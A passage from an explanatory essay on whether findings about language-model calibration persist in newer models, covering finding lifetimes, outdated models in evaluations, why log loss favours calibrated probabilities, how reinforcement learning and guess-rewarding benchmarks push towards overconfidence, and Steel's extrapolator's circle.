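The original papers date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to a Russian news report on the study, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. The newest findings had had less than a year to expire, so some will presumably expire later and add to the 22. The same report gives an average lifetime of about 16 months, but this covers only the findings that did expire and so leaves out the most durable ones. About 60% of the effects were still visible two years after publication. Lifetimes ranged from six weeks for a tendency to overthink simple arithmetic to more than three years for one racial stereotype.

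"Expired" describes the general trend, so a finding can expire while remaining strong in some individual models, as Queen and Zou note. If an effect had vanished from 16 of the 20 models and kept its full strength in the other four, its average would be exactly a fifth of full strength, and with a flat trend the finding would count as expired.

Calibration findings would fit these categories poorly. Suppose a paper reported 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, an overconfidence of 30 points. If confidence stayed at 90% and accuracy rose to 84%, overconfidence would fall to 6 points, a fifth of the original, and the finding would count as expired even though the models' confidence was no more informative than before. If accuracy reached 98%, the models would be underconfident by 8 points, and the finding would still count as expired. One of Queen and Zou's 22 expired findings, that models prefer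 abstracts written by AI, did reverse direction.

Their results suggest that findings about failures are likely to fade as models become more capable. This applies to calibration findings such as "models are overconfident on hard questions", at least while the questions stay the same. It is less clear why greater capability would erase a comparative finding, such as that post-training makes token probabilities worse calibrated than the base model's. To estimate how often such findings last, someone would have to repeat the exercise with a few dozen of them.

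### What researchers usually test

Most published work falls well short of either test. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Papers that used open-weight models (models that anyone can download) tested 4.6 of them on average, with a median of three. Even if three models came from different developers and all showed the same effect, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the effect exists in at least 37% of families.

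The models in these papers are often related or similar. About two-thirds of the papers used at least one model from Meta, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44% of the model mentions with a known size. Among papers that used commercial models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 95% included one from OpenAI.

The models are also old by the time anyone reads about them. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, looked at 1,845 publications that evaluated language models, many of them in medicine, and recorded the age of the newest model in each:

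| Year of publication | Median age of newest model (days) | Published after a successor came out |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 69% |
| 2024 | 482 | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 | 92% |
| 2026 (to November) | 531 | 97% |

Slow peer review is only part of the reason. Among the journal articles that appeared after a successor's release and had usable records, 81% were received by the journal when the successor was already out. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal, had a median age of 228 days in 2026, compared with 569 for journal articles. Gabashvili points out that a successor's existence doesn't make a finding wrong. But a reader who applies the finding to the current model is usually making a forecast, even if the paper doesn't contain one.

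Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, discusses a paper published in April 2026 which reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed "generative AI" on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions in the life sciences. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner does not fault the design and notes that the paper acknowledges this limitation, but the paper's general claim rests on one old model from one developer.

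If 97% of evaluations appear when a successor model is already available, most researchers could run a next-release test before they publish. They would write down what they expect from the newer model, run the same questions with the same prompts, and report both results. This needn't cost much. Parikh's tests of single questions and short conversations cost a median of three cents per model, though a calibration study with thousands of questions and long chains of reasoning would cost more.

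Comparing new models with old ones gets harder over time because companies shut the old ones down. By June 2026, a third of the papers that used commercial models from the three companies relied on at least one that had been shut down, and for 1,348 papers every such model was gone. Only 14% of the mentions of these models gave an exact version. If later researchers get a different ECE from a new model and can no longer run the old one, they can't tell whether calibration has changed or whether the results differ only because of how confidence was measured, prompts were worded or answers were graded.

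## Explanations as a reason to expect a finding to carry over

Suppose a 2017 survey of fifty families of image classifiers had found that calibration got worse with size in every one. A forecast based on that survey would still have been wrong about the language models that Anthropic tested five years later. Guo and colleagues' explanation would have been a better guide. They proposed that large networks become overconfident because they continue to train on images they already classify correctly. A language model that reads most of its text only once gets little training of this kind, so the explanation gave a reason to doubt that the finding would carry over to language models, which surveying more image classifiers could not have done.

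Knowing why a finding holds can support a forecast as well as limit it. If calibration results from something that every future model will share, one well-studied family may be enough, because there is then reason to expect little variation between families. Trott similarly argues that the internal mechanisms of language models most likely to recur are those closely tied to the training objective. One example is a component that uses the preceding token, which helps predict the next one. Trott looked for such components in Pythia, an open model family, using nine training runs with different random starting values at each of four model sizes. They appeared at about the same point in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied more. Even when there is good reason to expect a mechanism to recur, it may therefore do so only in some respects.

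For calibration, the main candidate for a shared cause is log loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises.

### Why log loss favours true probabilities

For each token of training text, the log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Take a question whose answer is "yes" with true probability p, and a model that gives "yes" a probability of q. The average loss is

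L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope is

dL/dq = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p. With a true probability of 0.7, the losses are:

| Model's probability | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. The Brier score is proper too.

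This doesn't yet show that trained models are calibrated, because a real model can't be fitted to the best probability for every question separately. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample using logistic regression, which can only fit an S-shaped curve. Half of the cases are "no", spread evenly between −3 and 1 on some scale, and half are "yes", spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of "yes" is 50% everywhere between −1 and 1, but the curve with the lowest log loss rises across this range, to about 81% at 1. Answering 50% for every case would be perfectly calibrated, since half of all cases are "yes", but it would have a higher loss.

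Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for losses such as cross-entropy, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities would lower its average loss. If a model says 90% on a group of questions and is right on 70% of them, replacing every 90% with 70% cuts the loss on that group from 0.765 to 0.611. A large network could represent such a correction with a few extra layers, so they expect, by a heuristic argument rather than a proof, that thorough training will already have found it. The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate, which fits the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that even very small base models were well calibrated.

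The loss in this condition is the loss on new data. The image classifiers of 2017 fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so a low training loss no longer meant a low loss on new images. Language models train on so much text that the two losses are nearly the same. This difference can explain both the poor calibration of the old classifiers and the good calibration of many base models. It also suggests that if a developer ran short of fresh text and trained on the same collection many times, the model might be less well calibrated.

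Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the argument to whole pieces of text. They consider all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and define δ as the difference between how often the model produces these texts and how often they occur in the training distribution. If the model produces them 60% of the time and they make up 50% of the training distribution, δ is 0.10. The model can be adjusted by multiplying the probabilities of all these texts by a factor s and rescaling everything to add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to s has magnitude δ, so unless δ is zero, some other value of s would lower the loss. In the example, the best value is two thirds.

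A small δ is a weaker property than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model with a small δ must sometimes produce false statements, at least about facts with no pattern to learn, such as people's birthdays. Developers want fewer false statements, so they have a reason to move away from the objective that favours calibration.

### From tokens to whole answers

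Log loss applies to one token at a time, while an open question can have many correct wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to meanings. If 70% of a model's answers to certain questions have the same meaning, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by making every wording of it less likely. To do so from the first token, it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up giving that answer. They therefore expect calibration where a base model can predict its own answer before it starts writing, which is realistic for a question about a capital city but not for a long calculation.

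They tested this on four families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of answer. Base models were almost always well calibrated when they answered directly, but became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. Their most common answer to school-level problems was nearly always right, but many individual attempts disagreed with it. For example, if 60% of attempts reach the right answer and the rest scatter over different wrong ones, confidence is 60% but accuracy is close to 100%.

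In a more direct test, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to produce immediately the spread of final answers that each model would otherwise reach in its own way. The better the add-on could do this, the lower the model's calibration error. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that others had already made versions of their main predictions, so some of the agreement is with patterns that were already known.

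### What post-training removes

Supervised fine-tuning still minimises log loss, so the argument survives it. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead. Suppose that, on everything the model has to go on, answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and that a right answer earns one point. If the model gives answer A with probability π, its expected reward is

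0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π

which is highest at π = 1. Log loss would have kept π at 0.7. A model that fully maximised the reward would always answer A, so repeated sampling would show 100% confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time. Actual training may stop well short of this, as the moderate rise in GPT-4's ECE suggests, but the reward pushes towards overconfidence.

Common benchmarks also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and a guess is worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds 90%. A model rewarded this way would need to distinguish answers above that threshold from those below it,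 which is still less than calibration at every confidence level.

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily damage calibration. The log-loss argument no longer gives any assurance of calibration, and the effect depends on the reward. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three Mistral versions is consistent with this account, since only the version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated.

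The argument doesn't cover stated confidence, even in a base model. When a text contains "I'm 90% sure", log loss rewards the model for predicting that a writer would put "90%" there, whether or not such writers are right 90% of the time. So an explanation of why token probabilities are well calibrated gives no reason to expect that stated percentages will be too. Some small models give nearly constant percentages, which is consistent with the explanation.

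### A predicted rate of improvement

A theory that predicts a number is easier to test than one that predicts only good calibration. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, predict how fast miscalibration should shrink as models grow, but they use "calibration" in a different sense. A model is entropy calibrated if

average of −log(probability) on its own text = average of −log(probability) on human text

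The left side is the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, and the right side is its log loss. Entropy replaces confidence here because it is the loss the model would have if its probabilities were true. No answer counts as right or wrong, and only the overall averages have to match, so too much uncertainty on some texts can offset too little on others.

Base models fail this test because their entropy is too high and rises as they write more. Pretraining measures the loss on each token after a stretch of human text, whereas a model that is writing continues from its own text, so this failure need not contradict the log-loss argument. A known correction would match entropy to log loss without raising the loss, but it requires adding up probabilities over all possible texts. That is computationally infeasible, so the correction is not an easy gain that training could be expected to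 find.

To predict the rate, Cao and colleagues imagine a very simple model that counts m training words. The frequency of the i-th most common word is proportional to 1/i^α, so a smaller α means a longer tail of rare words. Whenever the model produces a word that it saw only once in training, its later text goes off the rails. The number of words seen exactly once grows in proportion to m^(1/α), so the chance of producing one at any step is proportional to

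m^(1/α) / m = m^(1/α − 1)

They then measured entropy miscalibration in 19 base models from four families:

| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Computer code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

A tenfold increase in scale cuts the error by about half if the exponent is −0.33, but by only a fifth if it is −0.10.

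The theory correctly predicts the main contrast in both the older and newer families, which is that miscalibration shrinks faster on code than on prose. But with only three kinds of text, code had a one-in-three chance of showing the fastest improvement by luck. The formula also requires α to be above 1, so the figure for Wikipedia is best read as "about zero". The theory doesn't explain why the newer families improve faster than the older ones, by 0.13 to 0.15 on every kind of text. Cao and colleagues suspect changes in the training data, but only Pythia's training details are public.

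Also, m is an amount of training data, but the measured exponents relate error to the number of parameters, so the comparison assumes that the two grow together. In Llama 2 and Pythia, all sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the simple model gives no reason to expect the larger ones to have less error on code. The rough agreement is encouraging, but training several models on different amounts of text would be a much better test.

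### Two sources of confidence

Yax and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to predict their own accuracy and found that what looked like a single skill had two sources, only one of which carried over to new subjects. On subjects left out of the training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. Some of the improvement may come from the change of method, since the trained models made their predictions through an added output, while the untrained models wrote a percentage.

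The source that carried over was the concentration of each model's answers, which Yax and colleagues call output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 97% and each of the other three options 1%, its consistency is 0.88, but its chance of choosing the right option is 1%.

On medical questions, one Qwen model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with true accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99. The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training included easier and harder problems of much the same kind. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the predictions went back to following consistency. Consistency also appeared early in training, while accuracy on particular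 kinds of question came later.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to the information available to a model. Its own probabilities are available on any question, but it needs graded examples to learn how often they lead to right answers, and nothing internal to the model distinguishes a confident false answer from a confident true one. This explanation is a reason to expect the consistency signal in other families too, although the experiment tested transfer between subjects, not to new families. It is less certain that the signal will be useful, because consistency will separate right answers from wrong ones less well if reinforcement learning makes nearly all of a model's answers highly concentrated.

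*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found a similar limit in models that process images as well as text. Three models trained on their past accuracy learned how accurate they were overall, but not which new kinds of task were hard for them. The overall level they learned depended on the results used in training, so two models trained on a less accurate model's results underestimated their own accuracy by 7.5 and 9.1 percentage points. A developer that reused an old model's graded answers to train a more accurate successor would probably make the successor underconfident for the same reason.

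### The extrapolator's circle

An explanation helps only if the cause operates in the new model. Checking that seems to require studying the new model, and anyone who can study it could measure its calibration directly. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott reviews the book with language models in mind in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Khosrowi (2019) describes the problem in general terms in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose that X causes Y through Z in one population. To rely on this in another population, a researcher would want to confirm that X causes Z and that Z causes Y there. But those two facts already establish that X causes Y in the new population, which makes the original study redundant.

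Steel's reply is comparative process tracing, which *Models and mechanisms* proposes for animal experiments. The researcher works out the whole chain of causes in the population that is easy to study, then compares only the stages where the other population is likely to differ. The best stage to compare is a late one through which every earlier effect has to pass.

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, mould toxins that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Feeding them to people to see which animal was the better guide would have been unethical. Rats, mice and humans metabolized the toxin similarly at first, but at a later stage mice broke it down very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Laboratory tests on human cells also showed damage like that in rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole process in humans.

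Khosrowi accepts that this can work when the effect has already occurred and the question is what caused it. For example, people exposed to aflatoxins already had higher rates of liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Predicting an effect before it occurs is harder, because there may be no late stage to inspect. Khosrowi argues that the statistical data economists prefer can't establish similarity in such cases, and suggests that economists consider qualitative evidence.

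### An unreleased model with a secret recipe

A forecast about an unreleased model is a prediction of this harder kind. The chain of causes runs from log loss in pretraining, through a calibrated base model and post-training, to the confidence that users can measure. Outsiders can be fairly sure of the first step, since predicting text is still the usual way to pretrain a language model. But like someone who knows only that mice and rats share the initial stage of metabolism, they can't compare the later stage that matters most, because developers keep post-training secret.

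Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that the developer will pretrain in the usual way, 90% sure that a calibrated base model would result, and 50% sure that post-training would then leave its calibration intact. The probability that the whole chain holds is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.43

The forecast for the base model alone is 0.86. More studies of base models could raise the 0.90, but even raising it to 1 would bring the forecast for the released model only to 0.48. Qualitative evidence about post-training would help more. If the developer disclosed whether it rewarded only right answers or also scored the model's confidence with a proper loss, the forecaster could revise the 50% without seeing any calibration results.

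The developer is in a better position, because it has the base model before post-training is finished. It can run Nakkiran and colleagues' add-on test, which compares a model with its own answers and needs no answer key. The result doesn't measure calibration by itself, but together with their theory it supports a prediction about calibration. This is the partial knowledge that Steel's reply requires, and it could save work on questions that are laborious to grade. The prediction applies only to base models, or to others still trained on log loss, and only to questions reasonably like their training text.

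Steel also discusses interventions that change the system they were meant to exploit. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village allowed two rice harvests a year. Landowners at first relied on local labourers but then found that machines suited the faster schedule better, which undid much of the benefit to poorer villagers. Calibration research could similarly change the models it studies. If developers adopted the grading rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, the incentive to guess would weaken, and past measurements of overconfidence after post-training would poorly predict overconfidence in later models.
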